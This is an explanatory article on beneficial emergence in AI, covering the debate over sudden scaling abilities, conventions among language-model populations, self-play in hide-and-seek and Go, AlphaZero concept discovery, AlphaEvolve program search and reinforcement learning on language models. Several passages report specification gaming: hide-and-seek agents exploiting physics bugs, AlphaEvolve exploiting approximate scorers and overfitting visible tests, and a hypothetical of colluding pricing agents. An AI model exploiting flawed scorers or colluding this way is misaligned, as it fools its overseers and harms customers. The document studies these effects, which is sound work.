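# Beneficial emergent behavior in AI systems: new strategies, stable personas and shared norms

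## What counts as emergence, and when it is positive

Emergent behavior in artificial intelligence (AI) is behavior that nobody specified in the parts of a system or in their instructions. Some of it is useful. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained in 2017 by having it play the board game Go against itself, found corner sequences that professional players had not known. A chat assistant that helps with a tax form and later with a letter of condolence tends to show the same patience and habits of phrasing in both, though its developers wrote neither reply. Groups of AI systems can also settle on shared words. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), 24 copies of a language model played a game in random pairs. Each player picked a letter from a list of ten, and both gained points if the letters matched. With three of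 the four models tested, the whole population was using one letter by about the fifteenth round, although the instructions never mentioned a population.

New strategies, stable personas and shared conventions arise in different ways, and researchers who call them emergent do not always mean the same thing.

### Models, training and agents

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) describes such models as networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. This training produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with another question instead of an answer. All training after this stage is called post-training. A prompt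 is the text someone gives the finished model. It affects what the model writes next but does not change the parameters.

Post-training often includes reinforcement learning, in which behavior that earns a reward becomes more likely. In *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024) used it to train small programs to move around a grid of squares. A program lost 1 point for each step and gained 50 for each target it reached, so training favored short routes. The designers set the rewards but did not specify the route. Programs like these are agents, which are AI systems that choose actions over several steps, alone or among others. A language model serves as an agent when software carries out what it writes, such as a move in a game or a command on a computer, and gives it the result as text.

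### Abilities that appear suddenly in larger models

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) brought the word "emergent" into wide use in research on language models. The paper defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extending the trend from the small models. Arithmetic was a prominent case. In figures cited by Krakauer and colleagues, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1% on three-digit addition, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. Another case was a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design and 540 billion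 parameters, later beat chance.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the jump can instead come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability $p$, and $p$ rises smoothly as models grow. If a five-digit answer counts only when every digit is correct, the expected score is roughly $p^5$. That is 3% at $p$ = 0.5, 17% at 0.7, 59% at 0.9 and 95% at 0.99, so the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. If researchers count wrong digits instead, the expected number is $5(1-p)$, which falls steadily from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5 to 0.05 over the same values of $p$.

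Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on the GPT-3 family. When they rescored the same outputs by how many digits needed changing, the sharp jumps in multiplication and addition became gradual slopes. With larger test sets, even the small models scored above chance on the all-or-nothing measure. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two measures that give either full credit or none, exact match and multiple-choice grading.

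Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. Their analysis showed that the probability small models gave to correct answers improved even while their test scores stayed at chance. But they thought scoring was an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right. Schaeffer and colleagues responded for some of those tasks by showing that jumps by Google's LaMDA models on multiple-choice questions disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between a model's probabilities and the right answer.

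The later paper *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) plots test results against training loss, the model's average error in predicting text, rather than model size. On two multiple-choice exams, performance rose sharply once the loss fell below a certain point. This threshold appeared whether performance was measured by accuracy, the probability of the correct choice or the Brier score.

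Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a reason why both camps could be partly right. Scaling studies usually train one model at each size. Zhao and colleagues trained small models on addition from hundreds of random starting points, then tested them on longer sums than any in the training data. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, failures and successes, even under a continuous error score. The share of successes rose gradually with model size. A researcher who trains only one model per size sees a leap when one run fails and the next succeeds, and those two models do differ sharply, even though the probability of success changes gradually. The task also required a minimum model size, but this threshold was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

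Researchers are beginning to understand what changes inside a model during such a jump, at least in small models. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed models of 14 million to 410 million parameters through training, with ten random starts at each size. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, at a different time in each run and earlier on average in larger models. It coincided with new attention patterns, the weights that determine which earlier tokens the model uses to predict the next one. Copying those patterns into the version saved just before the jump gave it most of the ability. These models are tiny by current standards, and researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The scoring objection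 has therefore ruled out many of the original examples of emergence, but it does not explain every sudden jump.

### Order without a planner, and wholes that exceed their parts

Researchers who study groups use the word differently, and their usage doesn't require a larger model or a sudden change. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) say emergence occurs when purely local interactions produce coordinated behavior across a whole population, with no central institution directing it. In a flock of birds, for example, each bird adjusts to its neighbors, and the flock as a whole avoids obstacles. On a strict reading, nobody may reward the members for group-wide agreement or tell them what the group is doing. The letter game meets that standard because points depended only on the two players in each pair.

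More recently, Riedl and Rosas (2026) proposed in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that a system's behavior should be called emergent only if its parts together carry information about an outcome that no part carries alone. They call this synergy. For example, seeing one of two fair coin tosses gives an observer no information about whether the coins match, but seeing both gives the answer. Riedl and Rosas point out that this criterion, unlike the one Wei and colleagues used, does not depend on how researchers score performance.

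The same case can count as emergent under one of these usages but not another. Once all 24 players in the letter game use the same letter, the population has order that no one planned. But each player's choice now reveals every other player's choice, so the information is redundant and there is no synergy. A claim of emergence means little unless we know which usage applies. The broad definition at the start of this section, behavior not specified in the parts or their instructions, covers all of these usages, and we can apply the stricter tests in particular cases.

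### Surprise and usefulness

Krakauer and colleagues object to treating surprise as a mark of emergence. They argue that in physics and biology, a system has emergent properties when a shorter, coarser description predicts its behavior without the underlying details. For example, the equations for fluids predict how a fluid flows without tracking its molecules.

One of the grid experiments by Altmann and colleagues shows why, and also shows that emergent behavior can be useless. Two agents start in two rooms joined by a single door, at equal distances from it, and each has a target in the other room. Each takes the shortest path, so they reach the door at the same moment, block each other and never reach their targets. This would surprise an engineer who had tested each agent alone, because each one worked perfectly. Someone looking at a map with both starting points marked would predict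 it. The deadlock is the same in either case, and it arises only when the two agents are combined.

### Conventions and norms

When several agents settle on a common way of acting, the result may be a convention or a norm, and the two solve different problems. The usual starting point for conventions is the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 book. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account as still arguably the received view in philosophy. Lewis began with coordination problems, such as when two people want to have dinner together and do not care which of two restaurants they choose, as long as they choose the same one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), his analysis counts a regularity in a group's behavior as a convention if everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it given that the others do. There must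 also be an alternative that would have worked if everyone had followed it instead. Driving on the right is a convention because driving on the left would have worked too. Lewis added that all this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Norms matter where interests conflict, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the version in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's book *The Grammar of Society*, both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets nothing. A player who cares only about their own payoff defects whatever the other does. In Bicchieri's account, a social norm is a rule for situations like this that enough people know about and prefer to follow if they believe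 that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to follow it. For some people that expectation is sufficient, while others conform only if they also think they may be punished for breaking the rule. Any punishments are informal, such as gossip, ridicule or exclusion. *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri, 2014) uses these conditions to distinguish social norms from moral ones. "Nobody else pays" is a reasonable excuse for not paying one's dues, but "everyone else did it" does not excuse killing a prisoner.

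The boundary between conventions and norms is not sharp. Lewis thought conventions tend to become norms, since people who rely on a shared practice will reproach those who break it. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that this tendency is not enough to make a convention a norm, because a group could keep a convention without anyone regarding it as binding. The common letter in the letter game seems to be a convention of this kind, since a player who departs from it loses points for the mismatch but no one reproaches the player.

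When Flint Ashery and colleagues asked language models about the letter game, every reply described a game between two players. Agents that understand the game this way cannot have common knowledge about a population, so their shared letter does not meet Lewis's definition. It does meet the looser definition the researchers use, an outcome everyone expects where two or more actions would work equally well. Some philosophers reject the common-knowledge condition even for humans. For norms, steady cooperation is not sufficient evidence, because an agent might cooperate whatever the others do. Bicchieri's account suggests a better test, which is to show an agent that others have stopped following the rule, or no longer expect the agent to follow it, and see whether it stops too.

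### Four questions for any claim

Whether a behavior counts as emergent depends partly on whether it was trained in or prompted. If post-training rewarded a courteous tone, or the prompt asked for one, the tone is a success of design rather than emergence. The answer also depends on the level of description. AlphaGo Zero's training rewarded winning, but no one specified the corner sequences that helped it win. Krakauer and colleagues draw a similar distinction between quartz, whose electrical response to pressure was never anyone's goal, and software that people build or train to produce a chosen result.

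A behavior that seems emergent may have been copied from training data, which for a language model includes descriptions of many strategies, characters and experiments. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes the conclusion of Lu and colleagues that supposedly emergent abilities come from memory, linguistic knowledge and the use of examples in the prompt. Critics of the letter game similarly worried that the models had recognized a well-known experiment and reproduced its published outcome.

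One test of emergence is whether a behavior goes beyond what the parts do alone. When Flint Ashery and colleagues let their agents choose from the whole alphabet, the population always converged on the letter A. But individual agents already chose A overwhelmingly on their first move, before they had any history to learn from, so interaction did little to produce that consensus. With other sets of letters, some models showed no measurable preference at the start, and their agreement is much better evidence of a group effect.

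Bicchieri notes that many norms are not socially beneficial and that they are hard to remove once established. People may even keep a norm that most of them privately dislike, because each mistakes the others' compliance for approval. Cooperation can also serve a group at someone else's expense. If several selling agents came to hold their prices high and punish any agent that undercut the rest, they would have solved a social dilemma among themselves, but their customers would pay more.

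## Strategies found through self-play and search

A system stops learning from a fixed training task once it has solved it. Self-play avoids this by having the system train against copies of itself, so its opponent improves whenever it does. Suppose the defenders in a game find a barrier that stops every attack so far. The usual attack now earns no reward, so reinforcement learning favors any variation that gets past the barrier. When one does, the defenders have a new problem. The designers supply only the rules and a reward for winning, and each side's current strategy sets the other side's next task. Researchers call such a sequence of tasks an autocurriculum. It does not always lead to progress. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, players who keep switching to the best reply cycle through the same three moves.

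### Hide-and-seek

The best-known demonstration is the hide-and-seek game that Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI describe in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). One to three hiders and as many seekers moved around a simulated space with walls, two ramps and three to nine movable boxes. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game. After that, the hiders gained a point when all of them were out of sight and lost one when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite reward. Agents that strayed too far from the play area lost 10 points. They received no reward for touching boxes or ramps.

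At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran. After about 25 million games, the hiders were pushing boxes together and locking them to make shelters. About 75 million games later, the seekers had learned to move a ramp to the shelter and jump in. After another 10 million games, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building.

Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end at this point. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers began taking a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and riding it to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built. This favored larger teams. Groups of three locked 36% more boxes during the preparation time than a lone hider did.

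The sequence depended on the training conditions. The standard network was small, with 1.6 million parameters, but it needed 132 million games and 34 hours to reach the stage where hiders lock the ramps away. When the researchers cut the experience in each update from 64,000 short stretches of play to 16,000 or fewer, training never converged. When they varied the layout of the space less, fewer strategies appeared.

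Agents could ride boxes only because of a flaw in the simulation. An agent could push itself along even when it wasn't touching the ground, so it could stand on a box, grip it and move both. Other agents exploited errors in the physics calculations, and some hiders left the play area behind a shield of boxes. Baker and colleagues list these as unwanted behaviors, but the same process produced the shelters. The reward depended only on who could see whom, so training did not favor sound strategies over exploits. The difference matters outside the game because a robot that learned to travel by box in this simulator could not do so on a real floor.

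Even the sound strategies carried over only weakly to other tasks. Baker and colleagues gave the trained hide-and-seek agents five new tasks with the same kinds of objects and compared them with agents starting from scratch and agents trained to explore. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks. They learned to build a shelter around a fixed object slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch, even though the task resembles what hiders do. The researchers suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled with the original game to be reused easily.

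### Move 37

Board games leave less room for exploits of this kind, because the simulated rules are the real rules. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, beat the champion Lee Sedol. Move 37 of the second game, played by AlphaGo, surprised Lee and the commentators. DeepMind put the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000. This estimate came from a part of AlphaGo that had learned to predict the moves of strong human players, before self-play improved the program further. It suggests that AlphaGo was not imitating its human examples when it chose the move.

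### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the ideas behind surprising moves by looking for concepts in AlphaZero that people did not already have. AlphaZero learned chess by self-play, without seeing any human games. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be read from the network's activations, the numbers that its layers compute for a position.

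They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one moderately stronger than the other, preferred different moves. In such positions the stronger version's choice probably reflects something it learned late in training. For each position, the search provides a line of play that AlphaZero chose and others that it rejected. The researchers assumed that a concept explains the choice and that it corresponds to a direction in the activations, which they represent as a list of numbers, or vector, $v$. If $z_t^+$ stands for a layer's activations after $t$ moves of the chosen line, and $z_t^-$ for those of a rejected line, the task is to find

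$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{for all } t \le T.$$

The inequality requires the concept to be at least as strong in the chosen line as in the rejected one at every step up to $T$. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.) Minimizing $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$, pushes most of them to zero. For example, suppose a layer has only two activations, which are (3, 1) in the chosen line and (1, 1) in the rejected one. The vector (1, 0) gives the lines scores of 3 and 1 and ignores the second activation, which is the same in both. A vector of zeros would also satisfy the conditions as written, so a working version has to exclude it. The problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

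This produces many vectors, and some describe only a single position, so Schut and colleagues tested whether each concept could be taught. They collected other positions, which they call prototypes, that satisfied the same inequalities. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the final version's top move in less than 20% of the test prototypes. They trained the student to match the final version on some prototypes and tested it on the rest. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. Filtering for teachability removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

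A concept can be teachable and still be old. To score novelty, the researchers recorded the network's activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games. From each set they derived basis vectors, a list of independent directions from which the activations can be rebuilt. They then measured how well $k$ basis vectors from each set could reconstruct the concept:

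$$\text{novelty}(v) = \min_{\beta} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^{\text{human}} \Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^{\text{AZ}} \Big\rVert^2.$$

Here the $u_i$ are the basis vectors, and $\beta_i$ and $\gamma_i$ are the best-fitting weights. A positive score means AlphaZero's games describe the concept better than human games do. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed another 27.1%. Of every 1,000 original candidates, about 17 passed both filters. Because the score compares only samples of games, an idea that grandmasters understand but seldom play could still count as new.

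### Four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all of whom hold or have held world championship titles, took part in the human test. Each first attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

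| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The published article lists the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which does not match the scores it reports. A 6-point gain would match a result of 7 out of 16, as implied by the percentages in an earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023).

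In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to its natural square, while AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn advance and then retreated it to that same square. The advanced pawn left Black's king exposed, which made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen several moves later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying it and two of four afterward. Another concept, which favored space on the board over captured pieces, did not transfer. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle on that concept before the lesson but missed it in another afterward.

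Altogether, correct answers rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That seems too small, because this mix of gains and losses implies a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. Even with a standard error of 0.3, the average gain would be well above zero.

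So these players probably agreed with AlphaZero more often after studying its play. But the study had no control group, so it cannot show that they learned the particular concepts. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge, the lesson may simply have encouraged players to look for strange moves. A comparison group could have studied AlphaZero's play on unrelated concepts before taking the same final test. The student networks had a similar control, so the evidence that the concepts can be taught is stronger for machines than for people. The study also did not measure whether the grandmasters won more games.

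### Do human concepts fade in deeper layers?

If strong play relies on ideas that people lack, human concepts might be harder to find in a network's later layers, which are closer to its choice of move. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), looked for six human concepts, such as control of the center, in a network that plays at grandmaster level without search. Simple classifiers that read the network's activations detected the concepts with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but typically with only 50% to 65% accuracy by layer 15 of 18. Guessing would give about 50%. Accuracy was also lower in Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. For knights on secure advanced squares, it dropped from 84% to 72%.

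Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers of the network they studied represent chess in an increasingly alien way. AlphaZero does not show the same decline in how detectable human concepts are. In the 2023 version of their paper, Schut and colleagues tested AlphaZero for human strategic concepts from the same collection of chess positions. Their concept vectors held in 92% of test cases at layer 19 and 90% at layer 23, both near the network's output. The two teams measured accuracy differently, and Lomasov and colleagues' network had learned from positions evaluated by a conventional chess program, not from self-play. A concept can also become harder for a simple classifier to detect because the network stores it in another form. The decline may therefore be specific to that network or to the method, and it is weak evidence that strong play requires abandoning human ideas.

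### Evolutionary program search

Search can also produce new strategies without an opponent. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name. The user supplies a starting program and a scorer, which is code that runs a candidate program and returns a number to maximize. The system picks a program from its database and shows it to a language model along with other earlier attempts and their scores. The model proposes an edit, the scorer tests the edited program, and the result goes into the database. This cycle repeats, often thousands of times, and programs with good scores are more likely to be picked for later edits.

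The most prominent result is a method AlphaEvolve found for multiplying two 4×4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 grids with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using it at two levels brings the 4×4 case down to 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve started from a minimal outline and evolved an optimization program, which then found the new method. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that evolving the program took 15 successive edits. Novikov and colleagues describe the method as the first improvement on Strassen in this setting in 56 years, so the language model could hardly have copied it from its training data.

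On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in only about 20%. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. They concluded that it excels at finding combinations of standard ideas that were within reach but that nobody had taken the time to look for. They thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

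### How much comes from the scorer?

New ideas have to come from the language model or the user's instructions, because the scorer writes no code. The scorer determines which ideas survive, and it can also guide numerical tuning that involves no new idea. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) measured how far tuning alone could go in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* They examined 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve and took 36 programs from the middle of mathematical runs. They kept each program's structure fixed and let a standard optimizer adjust its numerical settings, using only 24 calls to the scorer. This improved 22 of the 36 programs. In 15 cases they compared the tuned program with the best program from the whole run, and the tuned program matched or beat it in 13.

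Much of the late progress in these runs therefore came from the optimizer tuning structures that the search had already produced, rather than from new inventions. Changes to a program's architecture were more likely than other edits to raise the score, but the systems made them far less often than they adjusted settings. About 30% of the lines of code they added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same program's lineage. Simpler systems may sometimes be enough. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new records for fitting circles into a space, at a total cost of $28, using a single script that makes one model call per round and keeps no database of past programs.

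People also supply part of the novelty. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. On a $q \times q$ grid, the first attempts left out on the order of $q \log q$ points. The researchers then told AlphaEvolve only that a set leaving out about $q^{3/2}$ points was possible, and it soon found one. For $q$ near 10,000, this raises the number of points left out from roughly 92,000 to a million. The hint contained no construction, though it may have steered the model toward a published one.

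Choosing a good scorer also takes skill. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem within a few hours, but the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

### When the scorer is wrong

Search can exploit a flawed scorer, much as the hide-and-seek agents exploited flawed physics. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve find loopholes where the scorer only approximated a requirement. If a curve must stay above zero everywhere but the scorer checks only a thousand points, a curve that dips below zero between them can receive a high score. In competitive programming, Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs on tests that the search had not used. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems, meaning that their programs improved on the visible tests but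 not on the hidden ones. On one problem, a system called ShinkaEvolve improved its score on the visible tests but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests.

One way to prevent programs found by search from tampering with their scores is to keep the scoring code fixed. In *RadonBench* (2026), a set of geometry problems, the language model may edit only four functions. It cannot change the code that counts resources and checks answers, and a separate evaluator recomputes the score of every answer a program returns. These measures do not help if the scorer measures the wrong thing.

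Newer systems also give the model more ways to test its ideas. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), an agent runs its own experiments between official evaluations, whereas earlier systems usually generated each candidate in a single request. In *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (2026), Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush combined teams of agents with formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof line by line. Radar Digital's *Google uses AI to optimize quantum algorithms by up to 290 times* (2026) reports that the largest efficiency gain was 290-fold and that the proof checker was Lean. A proof covers every case, including those a scorer doesn't test, but people still have to check that it proves the statement they need.

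## Whether reinforcement learning gives language models new strategies

Self-play gave game programs strategies that no one had taught them. Language models now go through related training, mostly on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a model can use any method to reach it. Some researchers think this training builds ways of reasoning that the base model did not have. Others think the base model had already learned these ways of reasoning from its training text, and that reinforcement learning only makes the model use them more often, which would make it more reliable without giving it new strategies.

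### How training on checkable answers works

Most experiments in this dispute use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of solutions to the same problem, and a checker gives each one a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method then turns the reward $r_i$ of each solution into an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma},$$

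where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Training raises the probability of solutions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. If one of four solutions is correct, its advantage is about 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If all four fail, none of them differs from the average. Every advantage is then zero (the working formula adds a small constant to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero), and the model learns nothing from the problem.

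Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model already writes occasionally, which is a good reason to doubt that it creates new strategies. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that models run into this limit most on the hardest problems, where a new method would help most. But the argument applies to a single moment in training. A model that improves on easier problems may begin to solve harder ones occasionally, and training can then reinforce those successes too.

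### Pass@k

Accuracy on a single attempt cannot settle the question, because both sides expect it to rise. Researchers therefore give the models many attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts at a problem is correct. To estimate it, they sample $n$ solutions, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $c$ correct ones and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

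Pass@$k$ is one minus the share of possible selections of $k$ sampled solutions that contain no correct one. If two of ten sampled solutions are correct, 56 of the 120 possible selections of three contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. The score on a whole test is the average over its problems.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds (pass@k) is $1-(1-p)^k$. Suppose a model uses a successful method in 0.2% of its samples and otherwise fails. Its pass@16 is about 3%, so a researcher who stopped at 16 samples would probably conclude that the model lacked the method. But its pass@1024 is about 87%, because the method was latent, meaning present but rare. If reinforcement learning raised the method's frequency to 20%, pass@16 would rise to 97%, and the researcher could easily conclude that the model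 had discovered a new method.

### Evidence that training reweights what is there

The best-known evidence for reweighting comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared how models did on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, grew into the tens or hundreds. On a mathematics test called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at $k$ = 128.

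Coverage, the share of problems a model can solve at least once, can fall while accuracy rises. For example, a base model might solve each of two problems in 2% of attempts. If training raises its success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, average accuracy rises from 2% to 45%, but coverage over 256 attempts (pass@256) falls from 99% to 50%. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made good solutions more frequent but had lost some rare ones.

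Lucky guesses are a problem for this method when $k$ is large. Answers on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to AIME problems that a model solved in under 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. In this small sample, there was no sign that guessing favored the base model. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a program has to pass a set of tests and is unlikely to do so by luck.

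Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, examined 29 grade-school word problems that a small model, always picking its most probable next token, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterward. When they sampled the original model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once. However, the original model succeeded in 23.5% of single samples, so these problems were never far out of its reach, and the result is weak evidence about harder ones.

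Du and colleagues also found that some gains have little to do with reasoning. In another small model, they identified internal features that training had strengthened, many of them related to formatting, such as breaks between steps. Adding those features to the untrained model's activations raised its score from 5.0% to 19.2% under a grader that required the answer inside particular markers, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. Under a grader that ignored formatting, the score changed only modestly. But another 2,000 steps of training raised the score under that grader from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training improved more than formatting.

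The results for agents that search for information are mixed. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, studied questions such as the nationality of a film's director, where the agent must find the director before it can search for the nationality. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the agent solved 77 before training and 81 after, gaining five and losing one. Its success rate on a single attempt fell slightly, from 36.3% to 33.5%. Zhai and colleagues concluded that training had expanded what the agent could do.

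Five gains and one loss are weak evidence for that. If the two agents were equally able, six disagreements would split at least this unevenly about 22% of the time. On mathematics problems that the training did not cover, each agent solved three that the other missed. The starting agent would also fail all 64 attempts about half the time on a question that it answers correctly in 1% of attempts. Zhai and colleagues describe the mechanism as reweighting, in which training shifted the agent toward those of its existing strategies that more often led to a correct answer. Their comparison with imitation provides stronger evidence. An agent trained to copy worked examples for the same 200 training questions solved 73 of the test questions. It missed nine that the agent trained by reinforcement learning solved, and solved one that the other missed.

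### The rewrite-grammar experiment

In all these cases the base model had been trained on a vast amount of text, so no one can be certain which methods its training data contained. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a model only on a small artificial task they built.

The task is to rewrite strings of letters. Each of 20 letters can expand into one or more longer strings. No two letters share a string, so each of these strings contracts back to only one letter. Suppose the rules are b → dff, c → ae and a → bc. The string dffae then contracts to a in three steps. First dff becomes b, giving bae. Then ae becomes c, giving bc, which becomes a.

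Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch on random chains of such single steps, both expansions and contractions. During reinforcement learning, the model received a string expanded from one letter and had to reduce it to that letter. A solution earned the reward if it had the right format, each step began where the previous one ended, and the last letter was correct. The checker did not test whether the steps obeyed the rules, so the model could earn the reward while breaking them.

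The model could write at most 256 tokens, and each step included the whole string before and after the change. On level 1 problems, applying one rule at a time fits within this limit. On level 2, it takes one step too many, and each further level, up to level 5, adds another step. Training used only levels 1 to 3.

Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 14 of 80 test problems (17.5%) when allowed 1,024 attempts at each. The problems were split into five difficulty levels, with only 16 at each level. The model solved ten at level 1, three at level 2, one at level 3 and none at levels 4 and 5, the two hardest. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts.

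Because the rules are known, Abdulsalam and colleagues could classify every step the model wrote. Some steps were what they call macro contractions, which combine contractions that depend on each other. For example, bae → a skips the intermediate string bc. Others were parallel contractions, which carry out independent contractions at once, such as dffae → bc. Neither kind had appeared in the earlier training. They classified steps that were neither single rules nor valid combinations of rules as spurious.

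At first the successful solutions consisted mostly of single steps. Macro contractions started to become more common after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered single steps by about 12,500. Parallel contractions became common later still. By the end, most of the model's macro contractions had appeared earlier in training, so the model was reusing them rather than finding each one once by luck.

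Doing two known steps at once is arguably not a new way to reason, and the untrained model might have solved more of these problems with a larger token budget. The experiment shows that training can combine steps the model already knew into a procedure it almost never produced before, but not that training can teach it new steps.

### Why failures matter

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which discards failed solutions and trains the model to imitate successful ones. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but leveled off. It also produced many shortcuts, but most were spurious.

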